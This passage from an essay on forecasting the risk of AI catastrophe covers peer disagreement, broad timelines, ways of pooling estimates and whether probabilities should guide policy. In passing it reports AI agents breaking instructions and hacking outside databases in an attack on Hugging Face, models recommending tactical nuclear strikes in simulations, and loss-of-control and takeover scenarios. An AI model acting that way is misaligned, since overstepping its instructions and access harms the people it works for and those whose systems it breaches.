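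The AI dispute seems closer to the milder kind, because anyone can check the outcomes of many AI forecasts without deciding who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to how worried people were. So if worried forecasters and sceptics set aside their arguments about catastrophe, the scores give neither group much reason to expect to be the better judge. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, but a forecaster who wants to discount the other side needs some other reason.

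King thinks that if it is unclear whether you are better placed than the person who disagrees with you, you already have some reason to doubt your belief, whether or not the two of you are peers. This applies to most people who forecast AI catastrophe, because they can't show that the other side is less reliable than they are, or that it is equally reliable.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

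In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to dates. He argues that when informed people continue to disagree about when AI will transform the world, they should spread their probability over a wide range of years. Anyone who chooses a narrow range must think a peer is very unlikely to see things more clearly, though between peers this happens half the time. Many of those who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb.

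Ord adds that many of the experts are themselves very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a reputation for expecting AI to arrive soon. He considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will do so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

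He suggests that it would be reasonable to simply mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023. Mixing forecasts means averaging the probabilities they give to each year. If three people gave AI an 80%, 40% and 10% chance of arriving by 2035, the mixture would give it about a 43% chance.

Mixing narrow forecasts can leave implausible gaps. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AI will arrive between 2027 and 2030, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2045 and 2050. If each thinks the other's dates are impossible, an equal mixture gives 45% to each period and only 10% to all other possibilities, including the 14 years in between. But if both experts may have been overconfident, those 14 years should get much more probability. Broad forecasts like Kokotajlo's already overlap, so mixing them is less of a problem.

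People who discussed Ord's essay mostly accepted that dates are very uncertain and argued about how to respond. One commenter, however, questioned what Ord was forecasting. Ord defines transformative AI loosely, as something like AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the pace of technological progress. The commenter thought these might happen years apart and would need three separate forecasts. Another replied that AI capable of causing both the unemployment and the faster progress would soon improve itself enough to be able to take over. If the first commenter is right, some of the uncertainty about dates comes from the vague definition, and a more precise one would reduce it without any new evidence about AI.

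Another commenter had already taken many people's views into account. Doing so made his range of dates a bit wider and his median later, but it also raised the probability he gave to very early dates. He didn't think the change mattered much. So Ord's advice may have little effect on people who already consult widely, but it could greatly change the estimates of those who have only talked to one side.

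The argument that a peer is right half the time has the same weakness as the equal weight view, since each side can deny that the other side's members are its peers. Ord's point about different fields is stronger, because it doesn't require a machine learning researcher to think an economist is equally likely to be right about AI. A narrow range is already hard to justify if the economist may know something important that the researcher can't evaluate.

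Ord's conclusion doesn't fully apply to the running example. A forecast of a date can spread across many years, but a forecast of whether a catastrophe will happen by the end of 2050 is a single probability. Broad timelines still affect that probability. Someone who was certain that dangerous AI would exist by 2030, and then accepts only a 70% chance that it will exist by 2050, should lower their estimate of catastrophe by about 30% if nothing else changes. Someone who was sure that it wouldn't exist before 2060 should raise theirs.

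### The case for modesty and the case against it

In 2017, Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky took opposite positions on how much people should defer. Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* argued that on almost any subject people should believe roughly what the experts believe on balance and treat their own view as one opinion among many. An opinion is no more likely to be right because it's yours, so an outsider who wanted the truth about AI, and could see everyone's qualifications and conclusions, would have no reason to trust yours most.

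Lewis wanted people to keep thinking for themselves. He distinguished between the conclusion someone draws from the arguments alone and the one they reach after taking everyone else's views into account. A forecaster might say, "The arguments suggest 15% to me, but given what other people think, I believe 5%." They should bet on the 5%, but the 15% is useful in a discussion because it shows what their own reasoning adds.

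The strongest argument for modesty is that people can easily claim to be exceptions. Almost everyone who rejects an expert consensus thinks they have found a mistake the experts missed, and most of them are wrong. Someone who makes this claim about AI therefore needs more than a feeling of understanding the problem better. A record of being right in similar disputes would be much more convincing.

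In *Against Modest Epistemology*, Yudkowsky replied that other people's mistakes don't show that you can't tell when you are right. People who are awake can know it, even though dreamers often believe they are awake too. He also thought that nobody follows modesty consistently. Most people believe in God, so a consistently modest atheist would have to defer to them. Atheists can avoid this by saying that only certain people count as experts, but then they are using their own judgement to choose the experts, and it is unclear why they may not also use it on the question itself.

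Yudkowsky also argued, in the book that contains the essay, that experts may have poor incentives to act on the right answer. He had believed that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was much too tight, and he took what happened after the bank loosened it as evidence that he had been right. This is only one case, and because he had learned the argument from economists who criticised the bank, it is a better example of choosing well between experts than of outperforming them.

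The comparison with dreams works best when the difference is obvious, as with the $450 share of the bill. The difference isn't obvious in forecasts of AI catastrophe, where careful people on both sides feel they have understood the issue, so feeling sure can't distinguish those who are right. But Lewis's advice depends on there being experts to defer to, and nobody is an expert on the whole question. Someone who defers still has to choose between the LEAP panel, the safety researchers and the superforecasters, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

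Modesty causes another problem when everybody practises it. Suppose Ana studies the risk of AI catastrophe and publishes an estimate of 20%. Ben's own reading of the evidence suggests 2%, but he averages it with Ana's estimate and publishes 11%. Carla also arrives at 2%, averages it with the two published estimates, and gets (20 + 11 + 2) ÷ 3, which is again 11%. Each later forecaster who arrives at 2% and does the same will publish 11%. After ten people, the published figures average 11.9%, although their separate conclusions average only 3.8%. A modest reader who trusts the published figures therefore counts Ana's opinion many times.

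Forecasters can solve this by publishing their estimates from both before and after deferring to others, or at least by saying which one they are giving. For this reason, the commenter who had consulted widely about timelines usually gives probabilities close to what he believed before deferring.

Copying can be harder to see. Kelly retells the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who had studied it at Harvard rejected it. Both groups had reasons, but they had heard them from different teachers. Students who adopt a good teacher's view may be more reliable than if they had worked alone, but their agreement adds no new evidence, as with Goldman's copying experts. The same must be true of many economists who learned the same growth models and many safety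 researchers who learned the same arguments about loss of control.

Opinions can be redundant even when nobody has influenced anyone else. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are certain to respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement should count as one piece of evidence. This matters for AIRO because its four models at launch came from only two companies, and models that learned from much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

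### Turning several numbers into one

People who agree to give every view equal weight still have to choose a rule for pooling, or combining, their probabilities. For estimates of 2% and 25%, the ordinary average is 13.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 7.6%. The choice of rule matters most when the estimates are far apart.

Suppose four forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 15.3%. Their median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5%. To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts the probabilities to odds (1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1), multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which gives about 1 to 31, or 3.2%.

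| Rule | The four estimates | If the lowest were 0.001% | If the highest were 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Taking the mean makes sense if each of the four forecasters is equally likely to have the right account of how AI works and how the world would respond. The account behind the 50% estimate then has a one-in-four chance of being right, which contributes 12.5 of the mean's 15.3 percentage points. The mean is hardly affected by how low the low estimates are, so one very worried forecaster can dominate it.

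The geometric mean of odds is more suitable if the forecasters are all estimating the same thing with random errors, and are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. Very low estimates have a large effect on it. Changing one estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% moves the result slightly more than changing it from 10% to 90%, though few people could explain why they chose 0.1% rather than 0.001%. A single estimate of 0% would make the result 0%, whatever the other forecasters thought.

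The median doesn't change when extreme answers become more extreme. This protects it from careless or mischievous respondents, which is a good reason to use it for surveys. But it also leaves out the views of a well-informed minority. If 51 out of 100 people say 1% and the other 49 say 60%, the median is 1%.

Averaging probabilities and taking the geometric mean of odds also behave differently when a forecaster divides up the question. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe from deliberate misuse and 0.1% to one from loss of control, and another gives the same numbers the other way round. If the two events can't both happen, each person thinks the total risk is 10.1%, and adding the average probabilities for the two events gives the same total. But the geometric mean of odds gives only about 1% for each event and a total of 2.1%, about a fifth of the figure both people agree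 on. Anyone who uses the geometric mean should therefore decide which question to pool before looking at the answers.

One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if a new fact doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds also double, whether the forecasters pool before or after they learn it. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the four estimates would become 26.5% if they pooled first and 21.8% if they pooled afterwards. The results differ because pooling afterwards with equal weights gives no extra weight to the forecasters who had most expected the fact.

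For the running example, the mean seems the best starting point when the estimates come from rival accounts of AI that nobody can rule out. If the forecasters broadly agree about how a catastrophe would happen and disagree only about its odds, the geometric mean is easier to defend. When the results of the two rules are as far apart as 3.2% and 15.3%, finding out why the forecasters disagree will probably help more than choosing between the rules.

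### What pooling can and can't correct

In the XPT, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A reader in 2022 would therefore have gained more than five times as much accuracy by combining forecasts as by picking the right group to trust.

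There was only weak evidence that the medians beat a rule that always predicted no change, and they didn't beat one that continued the current trend. Pooling works by cancelling errors that point in different directions, so it can't help much when nearly everyone makes the same error, as both superforecasters and experts did about AI benchmarks. The results also come from questions that researchers could settle within three years, so they only indirectly support pooling estimates of catastrophe.

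Sometimes the right pooled estimate is more extreme than any individual one. Suppose two forecasters begin with a 10% probability. One studies computer security and the other studies how governments respond to disasters, and each finds independent evidence that raises her estimate to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so using both takes the probability to 62%, while averaging the two estimates gives only 30%. If each had instead found reassuring evidence and moved from 10% to 3%, the combined estimate would be about 0.9%.

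Forecasters therefore sometimes push a pooled estimate away from 50%, commonly by raising the odds to a power greater than one. For rare events, this can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Squaring the odds would turn the two forecasters' 30% into about 16%, when their evidence supports 62%. It would turn the 3.2% from the four estimates into about 0.1%. The adjustment should move the estimate away from the probability the forecasters started with, but for AI catastrophe they often started with different probabilities or can't say what they were.

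If forecasters have the same evidence, it is wrong to push the combined estimate past their average. If two forecasters both moved from 10% to 30% after reading the same report, the combined estimate should still be 30%. Most AI forecasters share some evidence and have some of their own, so the right estimate will usually fall between the simple average and what fully independent evidence would support, often close to the average.

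A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If the errors of n forecasters are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people are worth about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only two, and adding another 1,000 would make almost no difference. One well-informed person from a neglected field could improve the estimate more.

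Forecasters should therefore not pool the best-known estimates for the running example as they stand. Weighting LEAP's 2%, AIRO's 6%, Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% equally gives a mean of about 11%, a median of 8% and a geometric mean of odds of 7.7%. But the LEAP figure is already the median of a large panel, while Hubinger and Amodei both work for Anthropic and their figures are minimums. Giving half the weight to LEAP, a quarter to AIRO and a quarter to the average of the two Anthropic figures lowers the mean to 6.9%. These weights are also debatable, but they don't give one person as much weight as a whole panel.

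### Giving weight by sub-question

Treating each person as one vote wastes much of what specialists know. Elga notes that you might count someone as a peer in arithmetic but not on euthanasia, so giving people the weight they deserve doesn't usually mean averaging everything they believe. In a forecast that covers several fields, the same person can deserve most of the weight on one part and very little on another.

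Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine learning researcher and an epidemiologist both estimate the three links in the running example.

| Link, given the earlier ones | Machine learning researcher | Epidemiologist | Weight on researcher / epidemiologist | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems that could cause such a catastrophe exist by 2050 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 80 / 20 | 0.80 |
| People lose control of them, or someone uses them for mass harm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 / 50 | 0.20 |
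| At least 10% of humanity dies as a result | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 / 80 | 0.14 |
| Whole chain | 13.5% | 0.2% | | 2.2% |

Averaging the two final answers gives 6.9%. Weighting each link separately gives 2.2%, mainly because the epidemiologist, who knows more about what it would take to kill a tenth of humanity, thinks it would be very difficult. If she had been the one who found it easy to imagine, the same weights would have raised the estimate. The forecaster should choose the weights before seeing the answers, since it's tempting to judge specialists more qualified when they agree with you.

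The weights should reflect independence as well as competence. If the epidemiologist got her 0.4 for the first link from a newspaper interview with the researcher's colleague, that estimate adds very little, so her weight for that link should be close to zero. If five researchers all took the same figure from one report, they should share the weight that the report would have received.

Pooling each link separately can also lose the connection between the links, the mistake that lowered the earlier three-link estimate from 3.6% to 2.1%. It is better to pool everyone's probability that AI will be hard to control, then ask the specialists for two estimates of each later link, one assuming AI is hard to control and one assuming it is easy. The epidemiologist's 0.05 might become 0.02 if AI is easy to control and 0.2 if it is hard, and the two specialists might then disagree much less than their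 original answers suggested.

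## Stating an estimate, or declining to

A forecaster who has combined several fields' judgements on the running example may arrive at an estimate such as 5%. If she publishes it, officials may use it to decide what AI companies are allowed to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think using it that way would be a mistake, however carefully she worked.

### The case against using a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued autumn 2026) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can generalise from past cases, deduce the answer from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

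Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect set of comparisons, but they think the difference in degree between AI extinction and car accidents is enormous.

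Scientists can deduce the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should happen. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Models based on the brain's computing power, such as Bio Anchors, rest on shakier assumptions and estimate only when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

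The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written explanations resembled anyone else's speculation. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also think track records can't show whose judgement to trust, but a habit of exaggerating small risks is easier to detect than they claim.

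A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, "the median expert said 3%" is a poor justification to give the people who lose out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. They think experts put numbers on vague fears, and officials then take only a vague fear from those numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15% and considered that optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%.

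People who cite their argument often overlook its limits. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction or to companies using them privately, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want them to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the XPT for doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept weighing expected costs and benefits for some other disasters, including pandemics. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), cites a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person a year in most countries. The running example could include an epidemic that someone starts with AI's help, so it partly covers a kind of disaster for which they accept such calculations.

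But 80 million deaths is only about 1% of humanity, and a forecaster would have to extrapolate to an epidemic ten times as deadly. Asteroid researchers extrapolate too, and Harford suggests the smaller AI disasters in AIRO's forecasts might help in forecasting the larger ones. Small AI disasters would be a weaker guide than small asteroids because, unlike small asteroid impacts, they may lead governments to respond in ways that make a large one less likely.

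### What the replies answer

One reply is that people can't avoid relying on probabilities, because their decisions imply them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He isn't an expert and doesn't know how worried to be, but he points out that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that would save more than eight million lives on average. The risk can't fall by that much unless it is at least that large, so anyone who finds this persuasive already thinks the risk might well be at least 0.1%.

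Refusing to act also depends on an unproved belief about the size of the risk. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk in the running example, and the same money could save 100,000 lives elsewhere. If a government cared only about the number of lives saved and rejected the rule, it would be acting as if the risk were below about 0.024%. Real governments care about other things and may doubt that the rule would work, so their decisions imply only a rough limit.

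Another reply is that describing likelihood in words hides disagreement. Hickman (2024), then at Metaculus, makes this case against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted the same phrases about likelihood very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same problem when they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", since readers could take the word to mean 1% or one in a billion.

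Hickman imagines two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. After such an attack happens, the first person raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while the second raises theirs only to 10.2%.

Hickman gives the first person inconsistent numbers. Someone who sees a 1% chance of moving to an estimate of one in a thousand should already estimate at least one in 100,000, which is ten times this person's starting estimate of one in a million. Nobody could have found this mistake if Hickman had written only that the person would become more concerned, so it supports her argument.

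She also thinks numbers are useful because people can revise them. Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspaper readers had to interpret "probably won't", "distinct possibility" and a flat no. That question was settled within three months, but when a forecast for 2050 rises from 2% to 6%, readers may wait decades to learn whether the change improved it.

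Another argument for publishing numbers is that readers may take silence to mean there is no risk. In a cost-benefit calculation, leaving out a danger does have the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Elsewhere the claim is harder to assess, and a number can also reassure people, as Khan's 15% shows.

None of these replies fully answers the argument about public justification. Reasonable people may still reject a number that is clear, consistent and open to revision. The point about decisions comes closest, because it shows that doing nothing needs justifying too, but it doesn't show that 5% is a better assumption than 0.01%.

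A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can forecast the risk. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz also observes that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions. If a government owes reasons to the companies it restricts, it also owes them to the people it leaves exposed.

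Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that taking away someone's freedom needs more justification than leaving things alone. But governments often restrict what one person may do in order to protect others, so leaving things alone needs justification too.

A bare 5% estimate of catastrophe can't justify a costly law, because a government needs the reasons behind the number. Sometimes it can use the reasons alone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers claim no expertise in AI, is sceptical of doom estimates but accepts that AI agents broke instructions and hacked outside databases in the attack on the website Hugging Face. People whose estimates of catastrophe differ a thousandfold could support a rule about securing such agents.

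### What a single year leaves out

Reducing a forecast of a date to one number loses a lot of information. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts peaks in 2028, but its median is 2030 and its 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Three newspapers could accurately quote 2028, 2030 and "possibly after 2050", and readers might think the figures came from three people who disagreed.

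In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term.

| Period | Chance that AI reaches this level | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later terms | 24% | 100% |

Even the most likely term has only about a one-in-three chance. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five. He also expects people to treat the named year as a deadline, after which they can say the forecaster was wrong. Many media outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, so he worries that its forecasters will lose credibility if 2027 passes uneventfully.

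Ord imagines explaining the whole forecast to a clever policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord considers this a much better summary than "four years", though it leaves out some of what Kokotajlo believes, such as the 63% probability that it will happen before 2033.

A broad forecast can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's forecast. The first speaker is emphasising the outcome that would matter most if it happened, and the second the most likely outcome.

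Kokotajlo's forecast also applies to the running example. His range ends after 2050, so he gives at least a 10% chance that AI won't reach this level before the deadline. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, even a forecaster known for early dates should give the first link in the chain a probability of no more than 90%. That probability could be higher if less capable systems could also cause the catastrophe.

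### Ranges, sets and conditions

A range of probabilities for a single event is hard to interpret, unlike a range of dates. If a forecaster says 5%, with a range from 1% to 13%, she probably means that other assumptions she can't rule out would give her probabilities across that range. She should accept the same bets as someone who says 5% with a range from 4% to 6%, but she should expect to revise her estimate more as she learns more. Officials need to know about this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor mention research on why two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for policy. One reason is that one forecast may have better evidence behind it, or reasonable people may disagree about it less.

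Some philosophers would go further and decline to give a single figure such as 5%. They think evidence can be too thin to support any one probability, so a person should hold a set of them, such as everything from 1% to 13%. They call this an imprecise credence. A person with an imprecise credence has no single probability in mind, not even one she is unsure of, and she considers one risk greater than another only if it is greater under every probability assignment in her set.

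Giving a set of probabilities instead of one seems an honest way to describe thin evidence, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 3%. Someone whose set runs from 1% to 13% can't tell whether to take it, because her set includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold. She could assume the worst or take an average, but the average would leave her with the single number she was trying to avoid.

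She can also miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose her probabilities for some event run from 10% to 80%. One bet pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. A second bet pays her $15 if it doesn't happen and costs her $10 if it does. Taking both earns her $5 either way, but neither is favorable at every probability in her range, so she may turn down each one when it is offered. Someone with a single probability would always want at least one of the bets. Adam Elga, the philosopher who defended the equal weight view, has used bets like these to argue against imprecise credences. Their defenders can reply that she should consider the two bets together, but that reply works only if she knows in advance that both will be offered.

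A very wide range of probabilities also makes it hard to learn from evidence. If new evidence multiplies the odds by four, a range from 1% to 13% becomes one from about 4% to 37%. A range from 0% to 100% stays the same whatever the evidence, so anyone who adopts it out of humility can never reach a conclusion.

Publishing several estimates, each with its own assumption, is often more useful. A forecaster might say 7% if AI is hard to control and well under 1% if it is easy, and readers can then apply their own view about control. Hickman suggests stating in advance how particular events, such as China seizing control of chip manufacturing in Taiwan, would change an estimate.

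It is harder to say what the risk would be if nobody tried to reduce it. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with asteroids, where one can simply calculate the risk if people do nothing. The commenter argues that there is no realistic future in which AI advances and nobody works on control, because customers want products that do what they're told and companies try to provide them. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. It seems better to conclude only that forecasters should name a particular rule or safety method instead of imagining a world with none.

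### Separating chance from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes other ways to express doubt. He distinguishes chance, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on its sides. He thinks ignorance matters far more for AI catastrophe. In one analysis, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure measures how often the models recommend them, but we still don't know how crises will develop or whether leaders would take the advice.

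Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn gives three reasonable answers to questions that sound similar.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star? (Probability) | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |
| How far is a star still possible? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly don't have one |

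Lohn would replace the single probability of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that it will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

Separating ignorance from certainty can show where people disagree. Lohn considers a sceptical group that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group that puts it at 25%. The sceptics might have 0.05% certainty of catastrophe, 49.95% certainty of no catastrophe, and 50% ignorance. The worried group might have the same certainty of catastrophe, but only 0.15% certainty of no catastrophe, and 99.8% ignorance. Both groups would then see equally weak evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. The numbers are hypothetical, and Lohn expects that real worried forecasters also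 see more evidence for catastrophe than sceptics do.

The example also shows that his formula is weak when ignorance is nearly total, because the probability then depends on the ratio between two tiny numbers. If the worried group had 0.05% certainty on each side, its probability would rise from 25% to 50%, though it had learned almost nothing. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead would raise the probability of a star from 33% to 42% and the worried group's probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 50%. Neither method follows from the evidence, so separating out the ignorance doesn't remove the need for judgement.

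Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent, and on the rule for handling conflict. Dempster's rule leaves out the cases where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory cases as ignorance.

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
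| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats anything below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. But suppose both experts began at 10%, and independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%. Multiplying the odds as before gives about 28%. An analyst who used the rule without asking what the experts' starting estimates were could be wrong by a factor of almost seven.

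Lohn admits that these rules can give strange results and that no single one is always best. He also notes that experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, because they have had less practice. His practical advice doesn't depend on the rules. He says policymakers should keep asking for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't.

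*We’re all going to die?* (2026), from a newsletter on international relations, accepts percentages for AI catastrophe as long as everyone understands them as personal confidence, not lottery odds. A forecaster can make that clear by showing where the number came from.

### The running example written out

Suppose an economist wants to publish an estimate. The numbers below are invented, and most of them come from earlier examples.

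> I think there is about a 5% chance that, by 31 December 2050, a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause will have killed, within five years of its start, at least 10% of the people alive when it began. This allows for whatever governments do in the meantime, and if they add nothing to the AI rules already in force, I would say 8%. Other assumptions I can't rule out give answers from 0.6% to 13%. Machine learning researchers gave me a 70% chance that AI systems capable of this will exist by 2050. Safety researchers and their critics were evenly split on whether such systems will be hard to control. If they are, both groups put the chance of losing control or of mass misuse at 28%, and epidemiologists and military specialists gave a 37% chance that this would kill a tenth of humanity. If the systems are easy to control, those two figures fall to 2% and 3%. Together, these numbers give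 3.6%. I am 70% confident in this reasoning, and if it is wrong I fall back on 7%, a weighted average of other people's forecasts. My own field helped me judge how soon companies and armies will depend on AI, but I am not competent to judge whether tests can reveal an AI system's hidden goals, or how many people an engineered virus would kill. If new tests persuaded me that AI is 80% likely to be hard to control, I would say 6%, and if they lowered that to 20%, I would say 3%. I consider these two results equally likely. If epidemiologists halved the 37%, I would also say 3%. Raising the 70% chance that such systems will exist to 90% would add less than one percentage point.

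Readers can check almost all of this. The estimate is 0.7 × 3.6% + 0.3 × 7%, or about 4.6%, which she rounds to 5%. The low end of her range assumes that control is easy and uses LEAP's 2% as the fallback, while the high end assumes that control is hard and uses Amodei's 25%. The two estimates she might reach after new tests average roughly her current one, as they should if she considers both results equally likely. Readers can also see that her estimate was 3.6% before she deferred to other forecasters.

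The statement also shows who supplied each number. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that most AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. An epidemiologist who has the same complaint about this economist can dispute only the 37%.

A falsely precise version would be "The probability of an AI catastrophe is 4.65%." The same inputs produce that number before rounding, but raising the chance that dangerous systems will exist from 70% to 71% would change it to 4.69%, and no expert can tell a 70% chance from a 71% chance. Readers can test a precise figure by changing one input slightly and seeing which digits stay the same. If the forecaster doesn't give any inputs, readers have no reason to trust the decimals.

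Decimals are sometimes appropriate. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% summarises many people's answers, and rounding it to 0% would be much more misleading than keeping it. A round number can also be falsely precise if it comes without an event or deadline, because readers will supply their own. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and soon afterwards describes it as a forecast for 2030. If the annual risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

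An evasive version might read "AI could pose catastrophic risks that nobody can rule out, and although experts disagree, society should take appropriate precautions." Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could agree with this, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Checking whether people with such different estimates could all agree with a statement is a good way to spot evasion, and so is asking what would have to happen for the statement to be wrong. A forecaster can also be evasive with numbers, for example by saying that the risk is between 0% and 100%.

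Other writers evade the question by declining to give a probability but relying on one anyway. They may say that nobody can know the odds and then call the danger remote or urgent. Véliz comes close to this when she says that predictions are all over the place because "we are clueless", but also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may well be right about the superforecasters, but if we were completely clueless, we would have no reason to favor their predictions.

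Forecasters can decline to give a number without being evasive if they explain why and say what they can estimate instead. An engineer who runs a power grid might write, "I expect AI errors to cause a blackout lasting more than a day about once every 20 years. I don't know how many people would die if every grid failed at once, so I have no estimate for a catastrophe." Someone who knows about food and water supplies could then use the engineer's figure in a longer chain of estimates.

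## Acting while the estimates stay wide apart

A government that has read the estimates for the running example still has to decide what to do about a risk that might be 2% or 25%. Karnofsky describes a sceptic who would wait to act until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. The arguments sound wild to her, and she doesn't trust herself to assess them. The people making them also seem to be a small, insular group who may be flattering themselves about their place in history. Karnofsky sympathises with most of her view but disagrees with waiting.

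### Waiting for a mature field

One of his reasons is lack of time. He worries that AI could arrive like a slow-motion Covid-19 pandemic, where the information is available but the situation doesn't fit any pattern that institutions are used to, and every year of preparation matters. If greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions.

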